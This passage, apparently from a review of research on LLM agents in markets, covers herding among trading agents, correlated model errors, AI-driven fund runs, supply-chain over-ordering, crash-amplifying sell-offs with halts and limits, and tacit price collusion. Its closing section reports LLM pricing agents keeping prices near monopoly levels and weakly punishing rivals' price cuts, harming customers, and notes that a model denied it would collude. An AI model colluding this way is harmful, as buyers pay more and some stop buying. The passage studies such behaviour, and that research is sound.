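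*Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* describes a simulation in which agents look up documents before trading. The experimenters vary how many documents the agents have in common. Because all the agents see the same market data and none can send messages, the experimenters can isolate the effect of shared reading.

*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test with current models. Each of 200 agents traded a $100,000 practice account at live US market prices from 1 to 9 October 2026. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, with five groups of ten for each model. Agents in one of the five groups were isolated, while those in the other four could read their groupmates' posts or notes. The practice orders didn't move prices, so isolated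 agents could not observe one another even indirectly.

Fayaz and colleagues measured how much of two agents' accounts was held in the same investments, excluding a fund that tracked the whole market. Among DeepSeek agents, this overlap averaged 14% in the isolated group and between 30% and 40% in the communicating groups. Without the isolated group, an observer might have attributed all of the overlap to communication. Among Opus agents, the overlap was slightly lower in the two groups that shared a team score than in the isolated group.

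A common tendency can lead agents to make the same trade even when they cannot copy one another. All 50 Opus agents bought the chipmaker TSMC, 46 of them on the first day, and five isolated agents bought it at the same price in the same second. Semiconductor shares then did badly, and the 200 accounts together lost about $112,000 on them. In the two groups with the worst returns, every member lost money on these shares.

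The experiment also used the order in which agents started each morning, which a queue set without regard to their past results. Some agents could therefore read a groupmate's new post, while others had started too early to see it. Seeing the post made an agent 6.8 percentage points more likely to repeat a phrase of at least eight words from it (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 11.8). Agents that started too close together to see each other's posts still shared such a phrase in 14% of cases, because they had read the same research or used the same templates.

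Reading a new post had no clear effect on that morning's trades. The estimated increase in matching orders was 2.4 points, with an interval from −4.1 to 9.3. But trading rules spread over several days. One Opus agent announced that it would halve its holding in a semiconductor fund if the fund fell more than 2% behind the market while certain other sectors rose. Five groupmates repeated the rule within 80 minutes, and eventually all ten adopted it in their reasoning or notes.

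This is good evidence that trading agents influence one another, but not yet evidence of an information cascade. To establish a cascade, a tester would have to know each agent's private information and show that the agent rationally ignored it, but these agents mostly read the same public news. Each combination of model and form of communication also had only one group, so differences between the communicating groups may reflect chance events early in a group's history. A follow-up could give each agent a private signal of known accuracy and then reverse the signal of an agent that decides late.

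Agents can still mislead one another when they share reasons as well as actions. A cascade forms when decisions hide the evidence behind them, so if all 101 kettle buyers published their signals, later buyers could count those instead of purchases. But in the experiment by Fayaz and colleagues, some claims lost their qualifications as they passed from agent to agent. A reader who counts five repetitions of one claim as five pieces of evidence is in much the same position as one who counts purchases. Some agents did the opposite of copying, and at least five in one Grok group wrote that their peers' shares were too crowded or that they would not copy them.

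### Whether different models help

If agents share a flaw because they share a model, using several models should reduce the damage. How much it helps depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated. Ross and colleagues measure this with the part of each agent's trading that the gap between price and true value does not explain. If this part has variance σ² for each of N agents and an average correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the agents' average is

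(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term disappears as N grows, but the second does not. The researchers gave seven models 64 market situations and estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term, ρσ², at 0.010. Averaging over many different models could therefore remove only about half the variance. By this measure, even a thousand such traders are equivalent to only about two independent ones. Wang and Saxena cite a similar result from a prediction market, where ten LLM forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

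Ross and colleagues also found that pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, and that sharing a provider made no significant difference. They conclude that using models from more providers does not address the main cause, but this goes further than their evidence. Their list has two models from each of four companies, so a panel of seven contains only three pairs from the same provider, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. The 21 pairs also come from the same seven models, so they are not independent observations. The unexplained part of a trade includes reasonable responses to recent price trends or analysts' views, which capable models might be expected to share, so it is not necessarily an error.

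A larger study supports their concern about capability. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. Wang and Saxena report that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a test with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different providers.

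Mixing models can still help with errors that belong to one family of models. Suppose the unexplained variance has a part P that all agents share, a part F that only agents of the same family share, and an individual part that averages out in a large population. With M equally common and otherwise unrelated families, the variance that remains is

P + F/M.

If P is 2 and F is 3, the variance is 5 with one family and 2.75 with four. Adding more families cannot bring it below 2, because mixing families does not reduce P. A false story that every agent reads adds to P.

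Wang and Saxena's results fit this pattern. The three models they tested responded differently to falling prices, so a mixture should deepen a crash less than a population of only the model that sells most readily. But all three sold their entire holding after a fake headline, and again after the fake press release that in 2000 cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes. A mixture of these models would have offered little protection against that kind of shock.

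Agents with different names may also share hidden components. In the October experiment, all four kinds of agent delegated research to assistants running on the same set of models. Of the 15 published trading-agent designs that Wang and Saxena examined, 12 used the GPT-4 family and 14 used news as an input. A tester therefore learns more by giving the agents the same scenarios and measuring how often they fail on the same ones than by counting their suppliers.

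Customers may not choose a mixture of models even where it would be safer. A customer who picks a slightly weaker model because it is different bears all the losses from that model's worse decisions, while most of the benefit of a steadier market goes to everyone else.

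## Coordination failures: investor runs, over-ordering and simultaneous selling

Agents can also harm one another even when all their beliefs are correct. A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for everyone than another available outcome but persists because no agent gains by changing its choice alone. A run on an investment fund is the standard example. Suppose many agents hold shares in a fund, and each must decide whether to leave or stay. The table shows what an agent receives per share.

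| | Fewer than half leave | Half or more leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave** | 1 | 1 |
| **Stay** | 1.2 | 0.6 |

If all the agents stay, each receives 1.2, and an agent that left would receive 1. If they all leave, each receives 1, and an agent that stayed would receive 0.6. Both outcomes are equilibria, and "all leave" is the coordination failure.

An agent's best choice depends on p, the probability it gives to fewer than half leaving. Staying is better if

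1.2p + 0.6(1 − p) > 1,

which means that p must exceed two thirds. Small changes in what agents expect of one another can therefore tip the whole crowd. If an agent thinks that each of 100 others will stay with an independent probability of 55%, the chance that fewer than half leave is about 82%, so it should stay. If it thinks that each will stay with a probability of 50%, the chance is only 46%, so it should leave.

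### A run on a fund by AI investors

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, replaced the investors in a more detailed version of this game with AI agents. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 are agents that can leave early and 20 never leave. An agent that leaves receives 1. To pay it, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and the remaining investors bear the loss. If W investors leave, each one that stays receives

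2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments.

At θ = 0.6, an agent that stays earns 1.20 if nobody else leaves and 0.79 if the other 29 agents all leave. If 20 of them leave, it earns 1, the same as leaving, so an agent should stay if it expects fewer than 20 to go. Leaving is best below θ = 0.5 whatever the others do, and staying is best above about 0.76 (0.77 in the paper). Between these bounds, "all leave" and "all stay" are both equilibria.

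Anand and colleagues compared Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, with LLM agents. When only one agent could leave, both kinds switched from leaving to staying at around θ = 0.5, as they should. Testing the agents one at a time would therefore have shown almost no difference between the two kinds.

With 30 agents, both kinds still left when the fund was weak and stayed when it was strong. In the middle range, the Q-learning agents settled on a sharp cutoff, all leaving below it and all staying above it. Some LLM agents left in that range while others stayed.

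### Why the Q-learning agents left too often

In another version of the game, the fund's investments return 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff is the same as before, so an investor that cares only about averages should make the same choices. The LLM agents did. But the Q-learning agents all left, even when the fund was strong, according to *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a shorter account of the work by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026).

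They attribute this to the hot stove effect: an agent stops trying an option after bad results, so it doesn't find out that it was merely unlucky. For example, if θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, staying is worth 1.6 on average. The agents give a weight of 0.1 to the latest payoff, so each default multiplies an agent's estimate by 0.9. Five defaults in a row reduce an estimate of 1.6 to 0.94, which is less than the certain 1 from leaving. The chance of this in any given five rounds is only 1 in 3,125, but training lasted 500,000 rounds.

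The agent now leaves, and tries staying again only when it explores at random. Exploration becomes rarer during training and happens in fewer than 1% of rounds by the end. Each agent that leaves also reduces what staying pays the others. Once the other 29 have left, staying is worth only 1.05 on average, and a single default pushes an estimate of 1.05 below 1.

At θ = 0.8, "all leave" is not an equilibrium, because an agent that stayed while the others left would do slightly better on average than by leaving. So this run is a learning error, and the other agents' errors make it harder to correct. Better training, such as a longer exploration period, could prevent the run. A true coordination failure would persist even with better training, because leaving would be each agent's best response to the others leaving.

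### Why the LLM agents disagreed

The LLM agents were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1-0528, a 2025 model. They all received the same description of the game, including the payoff formula, and ran with the randomness setting at zero. They still disagreed in the middle range because they made different predictions about what the others would do. The description gave no reason to prefer one prediction to another, so presumably tiny variations in the computation led them to different ones.

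Anand and colleagues used another LLM to classify the agents' beliefs from their written reasoning. As θ rose, more agents expected the others to stay, and fewer left. Disagreement largely disappeared at very low and very high θ, where beliefs about others don't matter. This pattern supports their explanation well, although written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what determined a model's choice.

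A split costs one group of agents money. If 15 agents leave at θ = 0.6, those that stay earn about 1.07, so the ones that left gave up money. If 25 leave, the five that stay earn only 0.90. A split also makes it hard for the fund's manager to decide how much cash to hold, because the manager doesn't know whether five investors will ask for their money or 25.

The LLM agents were more predictable when each saw only its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. Theory predicts a single cutoff in this case. An agent whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff treats every number of others leaving, from 0 to 29, as equally likely, which puts the cutoff at about 0.57 with these payoffs. The LLM agents' choices clustered around this value. The Q-learning agents did worse with noisy estimates, and some kept leaving when they should have stayed.

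Agents can agree on a choice that leaves them all worse off. When θ is between 0.5 and the cutoff, agents with accurate enough estimates all leave a fund that would have paid them more if they had all stayed. A tester should therefore measure how much money the agents lose as well as how often they agree.

The comparison between the two kinds of agent is convincing within this game, but it covers only one LLM. The LLM agents also decided only once, with no memory of earlier runs and no news of other withdrawals, whereas investors in a real run watch whether others are withdrawing. Newer models might also share a convention, such as always staying invested when both choices are defensible. That would remove the disagreement and could make the outcome much better or much worse.

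Changing the payoffs is a more direct remedy than changing the agents. Suppose each departing investor received only what the fund could raise by selling one share's worth of assets, 1/1.25 = 0.8. Investors who stayed would then receive 2θ whatever the others did, so no one would have a reason to run just because others were running. Real funds can do something similar by adjusting the price they pay departing investors. The hot stove effect could still lead Q-learning agents to leave a strong fund, but only after a longer run of bad luck.

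### How orders grow along a supply chain

Purchasing agents can do comparable damage when they buy stock for firms that supply one another. Researchers have studied this problem since the 1960s with the beer distribution game, in which beer passes from a factory to a distributor, then a wholesaler, then a retailer. Each firm decides every week how much to order. It pays for unsold stock and for orders it can't fill, but all four firms share the aim of keeping their total cost low. They can't talk to one another, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries usually take two weeks.

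A sensible rule can make orders swing widely in such a chain. Suppose each firm keeps one week's worth of orders in stock and, for now, that there are no delays. Customer demand rises from 4 cases a week to 8. The retailer has to replace the 8 it sold and raise its stock from 4 to 8, so it orders 12. The wholesaler's incoming orders have jumped from 4 to 12, so by the same rule it orders 20. The distributor then orders 36, and the factory makes 68.

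| | Usual quantity | After customers buy 4 more |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 4 | 8 |
| Retailer | 4 | 12 |
| Wholesaler | 4 | 20 |
| Distributor | 4 | 36 |
| Factory | 4 | 68 |

The increase doubles at every step. A week later the retailer needs only 8 cases, the wholesaler cuts its order to 4, and the distributor has so much stock that it orders nothing. Swings in orders grow along the chain, which is called the bullwhip effect. Delays make it worse, because a firm that forgets about goods already on their way will order them again.

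In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put LLM agents in all four roles and ran each version of a 25-week game 30 times. Customers bought 4 cases a week at first and 8 afterwards, the same in every run. The variation in the table is the standard deviation of total cost as a percentage of its average.

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost | Variation between runs |
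|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Even without help, GPT-5 mini and Qwen-3 had lower costs than the average for Georgia Tech student teams that had played the same game. But GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average, so a firm that saw only one run might badly misjudge the costs its agents would incur.

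Long and colleagues call this instability the agent bullwhip. They measure it by comparing the same firm's order in the same week across runs. The retailer's orders barely varied, while the distributor's and factory's varied a great deal, and the differences grew as the weeks passed. If a firm orders slightly too much in week 5, it has different stock in week 6, so it orders differently again, and its supplier reacts to both orders. The orders still varied when the researchers kept customer demand at 4 cases throughout, so all of that variation came from the agents.

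### Voting, spending caps and training

To reduce the effect of randomness, Long and colleagues had each agent generate 10 or 100 answers and place the most common order, but large differences between runs remained. They conclude that the models lack a stable rule for managing stock and make systematic mistakes, such as overreacting to unfilled orders. Choosing the most common answer doesn't correct a mistake that most of the answers share.

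The spending cap worked better. It limited each agent's spending to twice total customer demand, which left room for normal orders but stopped panic buying. For Qwen-3, it lowered the average cost by 22% and the highest cost by 45%. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the same study also reports that a budget limit saved Qwen-3 only 3%. Setting the cap requires a good forecast of demand. If demand tripled, a cap based on the old forecast would stop firms from buying enough to meet it.

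Training produced the lowest costs. The researchers simulated groups of games with invented demand and adjusted the model to favour orders that led to lower costs than in the group's other games. One model learned from all four roles, and a separate copy then played each role using only that firm's information. When the researchers instead trained four different models, each on one firm's experience and costs, the supply chain did worse than with untrained agents.

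The best version of the shared training rewarded each order according to the ordering firm's own later costs, and it beat the versions that used the total cost. These results don't quite support Long and colleagues' conclusion that agents need feedback on the whole chain's costs. The shared training seems to have succeeded mainly because one model learned every role. A company that owns the whole chain could easily arrange that, but four independent firms would have to share data or buy their agents from the same supplier.

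It is also unclear how much of this over-ordering is a coordination failure and how much is individual error. A tester could find out by holding three agents' policies fixed and searching for the best response of the fourth, say the wholesaler. If the wholesaler could have cut its own costs by ordering less, it made a mistake that better training could correct. If not, the problem lies in how the firms respond to one another.

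Sharing information had mixed effects. Telling every agent what customers were buying that week reduced costs for all the models, by 7% for Qwen-3 and 18% for GPT-5 mini. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility helped an older model, GPT-4o mini, but the more advanced models did worse with this extra information than with the current figure alone. Data on stock levels often made the swings larger. In Croson and Donohue's experiment with people, sharing stock data had reduced the swings but not eliminated them. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes that experiment and recreates it with LLMs. A firm therefore can't assume that a remedy developed for human managers will work for agents.

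All four firms in each of Long and colleagues' games ran the same model, which is unlikely in a real supply chain. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) mixes LLM agents that only react to recent numbers with others that try to anticipate their partners. It attributes the bullwhip effect to friction between players who reason at different depths. If so, upgrading one firm's agent may not reduce the effect until its partners' agents can reason at a similar depth.

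### Selling at the same time

Agents on an exchange can cause a crash by reacting in the same way within a few minutes, even if they don't predict one another's choices. Wang and Saxena studied this with the simulated market described earlier, in which each agent holds 300 shares and value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price falls below the true value of $100.

The agents' decisions came from three current models, which responded differently to news and prices.

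| Model | Sells after a fake headline | Without a headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | In 77% of cases | Doesn't trade |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | In 100% | Sells after large falls if it is already losing money |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | In 100% | Often buys after a fall, but sometimes sells if it is already losing money |

The fake headline said that regulators were investigating the company. The headline rarely crashed the market with 100 DeepSeek agents, usually did with 200 and always did with 300. Crash rates were similar with the other two models.

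These are surprisingly small numbers of shares. The 300 agents own 90,000 between them, while a separate shock in the same market, a 120,000-share sale, lowers the price by only 2.6%. The speed of selling explains the difference. If somebody sells q shares a second, the price falls by q/80 dollars, the point at which the value traders buy just as fast. The 120,000-share sale takes ten minutes, or 200 shares a second, so the formula gives a fall of $2.50, close to the simulated result. For the third shock, 220,000 shares in five minutes, the formula gives $9.17, and the simulated price fell by 9.2%.

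By this formula, 200 agents that sell everything within one 240-second decision cycle should lower the price by about $3.10, less than the 5% that counts as a crash. The actual drop can be larger because each agent sells all 300 shares in one order, several orders can arrive together by chance, and each order moves the price further once the market is volatile. When Wang and Saxena removed the effect of volatility, or split each agent's sale into four orders, 200 agents never crashed the market. With 400 agents, splitting the orders no longer helped, and the market crashed in every headline run.

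The other two shocks involved no false news. DeepSeek agents turned the 2.6% fall into a crash in 32% of runs with 200 agents and 94% with 300. Gemini agents bought some of the shares on offer, but 800 of them still caused a crash in 92% of runs. Luna agents had no effect because they ignored the price. DeepSeek agents also deepened the crash that would have happened without them, from 9.2% to 13.8% with 200 agents, 17.3% with 400 and 23.7% with 800.

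In that deepened crash, the investors behind 400 DeepSeek agents ended up 6.9% worse off than one who had held the shares, because the agents sold low and the price recovered. Each investor would have gained by switching to an agent that held on, even if no one else had switched. By the definition used here, this is a shared error rather than a coordination failure. In principle, the market could correct it as investors noticed their losses and changed agents. But crashes are rare, and between them an agent that sells after prices fall may look prudent.

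The situation changes if a low price itself forces investors to sell. An investor who has borrowed money to buy shares may have to sell during the fall instead of waiting for the recovery. Investors then do better by selling before the others, and the crash becomes a true run.

### Halts and stop-losses

Wang and Saxena tested three controls. An automatic halt froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall. Hard limits capped each agent's position and stopped the agent from trading once it had lost 3%. A source check let an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it. The halt and the limits ran outside the language model, so they didn't depend on its speed or judgment. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

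| Controls | Fake headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market without agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The source check gave the best protection against the fake headline, but it couldn't help with the sales because they involved no headline. The halt helped in all three cases, and it also helped investors after true bad news. When the share's real value fell by 8%, 400 agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value. With the halt and the limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

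The hard limits in the table stop an agent from trading once it reaches its loss limit, whereas a stop-loss order sells its shares. With stop-losses at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The first sales lowered the price enough to trigger other agents' orders, which triggered more. The automatic halt could not prevent this because the stop-loss orders ran at the broker and bypassed it. With the halt switched on, the large sale led to a fall of more than half in all 150 runs.

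The exchange's own rule pauses trading when the price stays at the edge of a 5% band around its average over the previous five minutes. This pause never started after the headline. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. The pause did start during the 220,000-share crash, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened that fall from 9.2% to 12.9%.

The evidence for halts and hard limits is strong within this simulated market, but it depends on value traders who always return. They never run out of money or become too afraid to buy, so a ten-minute halt reliably gives them time to act. In the crash of May 2010, many buyers withdrew. A tester could add buyers that leave when trading stops, to see whether a halt would then only postpone the fall.

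### Spreading out the decisions

The one large exception to the headline crashes came when agents made decisions at different times. When each of 400 agents had its own decision cycle of 60 to 600 seconds, only 13% of runs crashed. The agents were still trying to sell the same shares, but the value traders had more time to buy them. With 600 agents, the different cycles were not enough to prevent crashes.

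In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (October 2026), Kohli found something similar in a model of automated wealth management. Each simulated client has an agent that spreads her money over 20 large US shares and cash. The agent uses one of several AI models to form views on the shares, and it also follows automatic risk rules. One rule reduces the client's shareholdings as the market becomes more volatile, halving them if measured volatility is twice her limit. Another halves them after a 15% loss.

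Kohli measured how much the agents themselves cause the share index to fall over five days. In the worst 1% of cases, the fall exceeded 1.41% when agents managed 5% of the market and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These thresholds were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as with a traditional automated adviser that held the same views but reviewed clients once a month on different days. Each ratio is based on only three runs, and the ratio for agents managing 5% of the market is 1.82 ± 0.79.

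The table shows how much various changes reduced this measure when agents managed 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on the agents' worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally common AI providers instead of one dominant one | +0.2% |
| Each sale takes five days | −24% |
| Clients' risk rules have different settings | −52% |
| A cap on agents' trading on days when they trade heavily | −35% |
| The last three together | −63% |

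Using more providers had no effect on the index because the agents' views mostly moved money from one share to another. If a popular model starts to rate banks poorly, its agents sell bank shares and buy others, which lowers bank share prices but hardly moves the index. The risk rules, however, make agents sell all their shares at once. A simulation with a single share, like Wang and Saxena's, can't distinguish switching between shares from selling everything, because its agents have nothing else to buy.

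The best remedy also depended on the rule. Varying the settings cut the measure by 65% when all agents reacted to volatility, but had no clear effect when they all reacted to losses. Slower selling worked better against the loss rule. All the agents see volatility at once, however slowly they trade, but when many agents suddenly halve their portfolios, they cause further losses that trigger the rule for others.

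This is a good argument for testing risk rules separately from AI models, but it is weak evidence that the choice of provider matters little for market-wide crashes. Kohli's agents follow the same kinds of risk rule whichever provider they use, so changing providers could not have made those rules more varied. In Wang and Saxena's market, where the language model decided when to sell, mixing three models made the deepened crash smaller. Which result applies depends on whether a client's agent follows a fixed rule or decides for itself when to sell as prices fall.

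In Kohli's model, a false signal to one provider's agents lowered the index more when that provider supplied most of the agents. The index fell by up to 1.05% when the provider supplied about 80% of them, compared with 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 crash, the market fell 39.7% without the agents and 8.6 percentage points more with them. In the 2008 crisis, the agents made the final low slightly shallower, because they sold early and had started buying again before the bottom. Someone who tested such agents only on the 2008 crisis might conclude that they were harmless.

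The model has important gaps, most of which Kohli, an independent researcher, acknowledges. The agents are simple programs whose correlations come from measurements of real AI models. Other investors are represented only by a price-impact formula, so they can neither rush in to buy nor sell ahead of the agents. Under this formula, each additional share sold moves the price less than the one before, which keeps a chain of sales from growing out of control. When Kohli used a formula in which every share had the same effect, and gave all agents the risk rules, the measure rose from 3.08% to 10.52% as the agents grew from 5% to 20% of the market.

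Clients did not measurably lose from the combined remedy, which suggests platforms could adopt it at little cost. But Kohli compared a market where everyone sells slowly with one where nobody does, so the runs don't show what happens to one client whose agent sells at once while the others take five days. If that client gets a better price by selling first, every client has a reason to ask for a faster agent, and slow selling will not last unless a platform or regulator requires it. A tester could check this by simulating one fast agent among slow ones and comparing its results with theirs.

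## Collusion among pricing and trading agents

In tacit collusion, sellers' agents coordinate well and buyers pay higher prices as a result, whereas in a run on a fund, agents lose money because they fail to coordinate. Trading agents can similarly coordinate by holding back their orders, which loses money for the investors who trade with them.

Testing one agent alone can't reveal collusion, because the harm comes from what the agents do together. An agent with no competitors is right to charge a high price, and a test against a rival with a fixed price only shows whether the agent finds the best reply. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested five models as monopolists before letting any compete. GPT-4 did best, coming close to the ideal price within 100 rounds in all three of its runs and then earning 99% of the highest possible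 profit in 96% of rounds. When two copies of GPT-4 later competed with each other, they charged well above the competitive price. Asking the model didn't reveal the problem either, since ChatGPT answered no when the researchers asked whether it would lead a merchant into collusion.

### The competitive price and the monopoly price

Most of this research uses a simulated market from a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and three co-authors. Each unit costs a seller $1, and the products differ slightly, so a seller that charges a little more than its rival loses some customers but not all of them. Out of 100 potential customers, seller i gets

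qᵢ = 100 × exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [1 + Σⱼ exp((2 − pⱼ)/0.25)],

where pᵢ is its price and the sum runs over all sellers. The 1 stands for the option of buying nothing.

With two sellers, the only equilibrium of a single round is for both to charge $1.47. Researchers call this the competitive price, although it is above cost. Each seller earns $22.29, and about six customers buy nothing. A monopolist owning both sellers would charge $1.92 for each product and earn $33.75 from each, and 27 customers would buy nothing. Collusion therefore hurts people who stop buying as well as those who pay more.

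The profit-gain index measures where a market lies between these two points:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The profit index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit, so sellers that average $28 in profit have an index of about 0.5. A low index doesn't always mean low prices. Sellers that price far above the monopoly level lose so many customers that their profits fall, which can even make the index negative. Testers should therefore always report the price alongside the index.

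### Punishment or poor learning

If both sellers charge $1.92, either can gain by cutting its price. Its best cut is to $1.66, which raises its profit for that round from $33.75 to about $41.20. In the earlier game with prices of £10 and £9, the threat of a permanent price cut was enough to prevent this, and the same logic applies here. Let D be the profit from undercutting, C the profit from colluding and N the competitive profit. If a price cut ends the collusion for good, a seller does better by keeping its price high when

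δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N),

where δ is the value it places on a dollar earned in the next round compared with a dollar now. In this market the threshold is about 0.39, so even a fairly impatient seller has reason to hold the price.

Agents can keep prices high by punishing rivals that undercut them, but prices can also stay high because the agents haven't discovered that undercutting is profitable. The two cases look identical on a price chart and need different remedies. Better training would remove a learning error, but it could make punishment work more reliably. Single-round regret can't distinguish the cases, since a price cut would bring a short-term gain in both.

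The usual way to tell them apart is to force a price cut:

1. Let the agents compete until their prices settle.
2. Override one agent's choice for a single round and lower its price.
3. Return control to the agent and record both prices over the following rounds.
4. Compare the profit of the agent that cut its price with its profit in an identical run without the cut.

If the rival responds to the forced price cut by lowering its own price, the first agent earns less overall, and prices then recover, the threat of punishment was sustaining the high price. If the rival does nothing and the first agent profits, that agent had been missing a chance to earn more by cutting its price. A permanent fall in prices is harder to interpret, because it could be a lasting punishment, or the forced cut could have disrupted a high price that nothing was sustaining.

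Calvano and his co-authors applied this test to Q-learning agents, which started with no knowledge of the market and remembered only the previous round's prices. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the agents typically reached a profit-gain index of 0.7 to 0.9. They also learned to punish price cuts without being programmed to. When the researchers forced one agent to undercut, the other cut its price too, and both returned to the old price over several rounds.

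Later researchers questioned how general this result is. As Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, some showed that seemingly collusive prices can appear when agents explore too little, and others that the outcome depends on the design of the learning algorithm. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) give an example from a more competitive market, where every customer buys from the cheapest seller. They ran all pairings of seven standard learning algorithms for ten million rounds. Of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. But when two UCB agents were paired, they kept their prices close to the maximum, even though either could have taken the whole market by charging slightly less. UCB chooses the option that looks best after an allowance for uncertainty. It learned only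 from its own profits, not from its rival's price, so it couldn't follow a rule such as "cut the price if the rival did". Poor learning is therefore the likelier explanation for the high prices.

The length of the test also matters. Pairs of algorithms that learned only from their own profits took between 100,000 and ten million rounds to reach competitive prices. A tester who stopped after a thousand rounds would have found high prices in many markets that eventually became competitive.

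### Language models keep prices high from the start

Q-learning is impractical for a real shop because it takes hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn sensible prices. Language models avoid this delay. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents into the Calvano market for 300 rounds at a time. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself but not send messages. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they contained no suggestion of collusion or information about who or what was setting the other price.

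The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One version repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to try risky or aggressive options and reminded it that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to a monopolist's. With the second, the average price was $1.69 and the profit-gain index was about 0.55. The reminder didn't give the agents new information, because agents with the first version also knew, when asked, that undercutting increases sales.

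A merchant could easily write either version without thinking about competition law. Individual merchants have some reason to prefer the second, because when the researchers paired agents using the two versions, the agent with the second undercut the other and earned more.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit was $27.19, which gives an index of 0.43. If both sellers had charged $1.79 in every round, the index would have been about 0.89. Prices must therefore have varied across runs, sellers or rounds, and collusion was much less successful in some markets than in others, which the averages don't show.

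The agents' notes suggested that they feared price wars. To test whether this fear affected prices, the researchers returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced all of an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Across 3,024 such trials, the agent charged about 4 cents more on average. Replacing the notes with a sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. These opposite results are good evidence that the content of the sentence changed the price, rather than the loss of the agent's other notes. But the trials covered only rounds 2 to 13, and 4 cents is only a small part of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

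There is less evidence that the agents really punished price cuts. Fish and colleagues estimated that with the first version of the instructions, an agent lowered its price by about 1 cent after its rival had cut by 10 cents, and that roughly half of any change carried over into the next round. The most profitable one-round cut from the monopoly price is 26 cents. A seller that made it would gain $7.40 and, by these estimates, lose about $2.60 in later rounds because of its rival's response. Retaliation that weak wouldn't deter a seller that knew about it. But the estimates mostly reflect ordinary price changes, and agents might respond more strongly to a large cut. Forcing one agent to undercut the other would settle the question, and the researchers' technique of restarting finished runs is well suited to this test.

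Buyers can collude as well. In a repeated auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, two GPT-4 agents valued the item equally, so competition should have left them almost no profit. Agents reminded that lower bids mean higher profits paid only about 77% of the item's value on average. Those reminded that higher bids win more often paid almost the full value.

### Patience, information and the number of sellers

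Real competitors are unlikely to run identical agents with identical instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how differences in patience affect prices, using a version of DeepSeek-R1 in the same market, with ten runs per condition. Two patient agents, told to value the next round's profit at 95% of the current round's, charged $1.80 on average. Two myopic agents, told to consider only the current round's profit, charged the competitive price of $1.47. When a patient agent competed with a myopic one, the average price was $1.62.

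That is a large improvement for customers, but about half of the extra profit remains. If both sellers charged the average price, the profit-gain index would fall from 0.91 to 0.49. Some of the remaining profit may not come from collusion. In a typical run the patient agent charged $1.65 and the myopic one $1.60, although the myopic agent's best reply was about $1.55. A myopic agent doesn't take future retaliation into account, so it probably just failed to find the best price, which cost it less than 1% of its profit.

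Unequal information had a similar effect. When only one agent could see its rival's past prices, the average price was $1.58. Theory predicts this, because a seller that can't see price cuts can't punish them. If the rival notices a cut only with probability ρ, the condition for keeping the price high becomes

δ ≥ (D − C) / [D − C + ρ(C − N)].

When ρ is 0.1, the threshold in this market rises from 0.39 to 0.87. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning agent also kept prices low, but pairing a large model with a smaller one did not. Those two models charged $1.78, and the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

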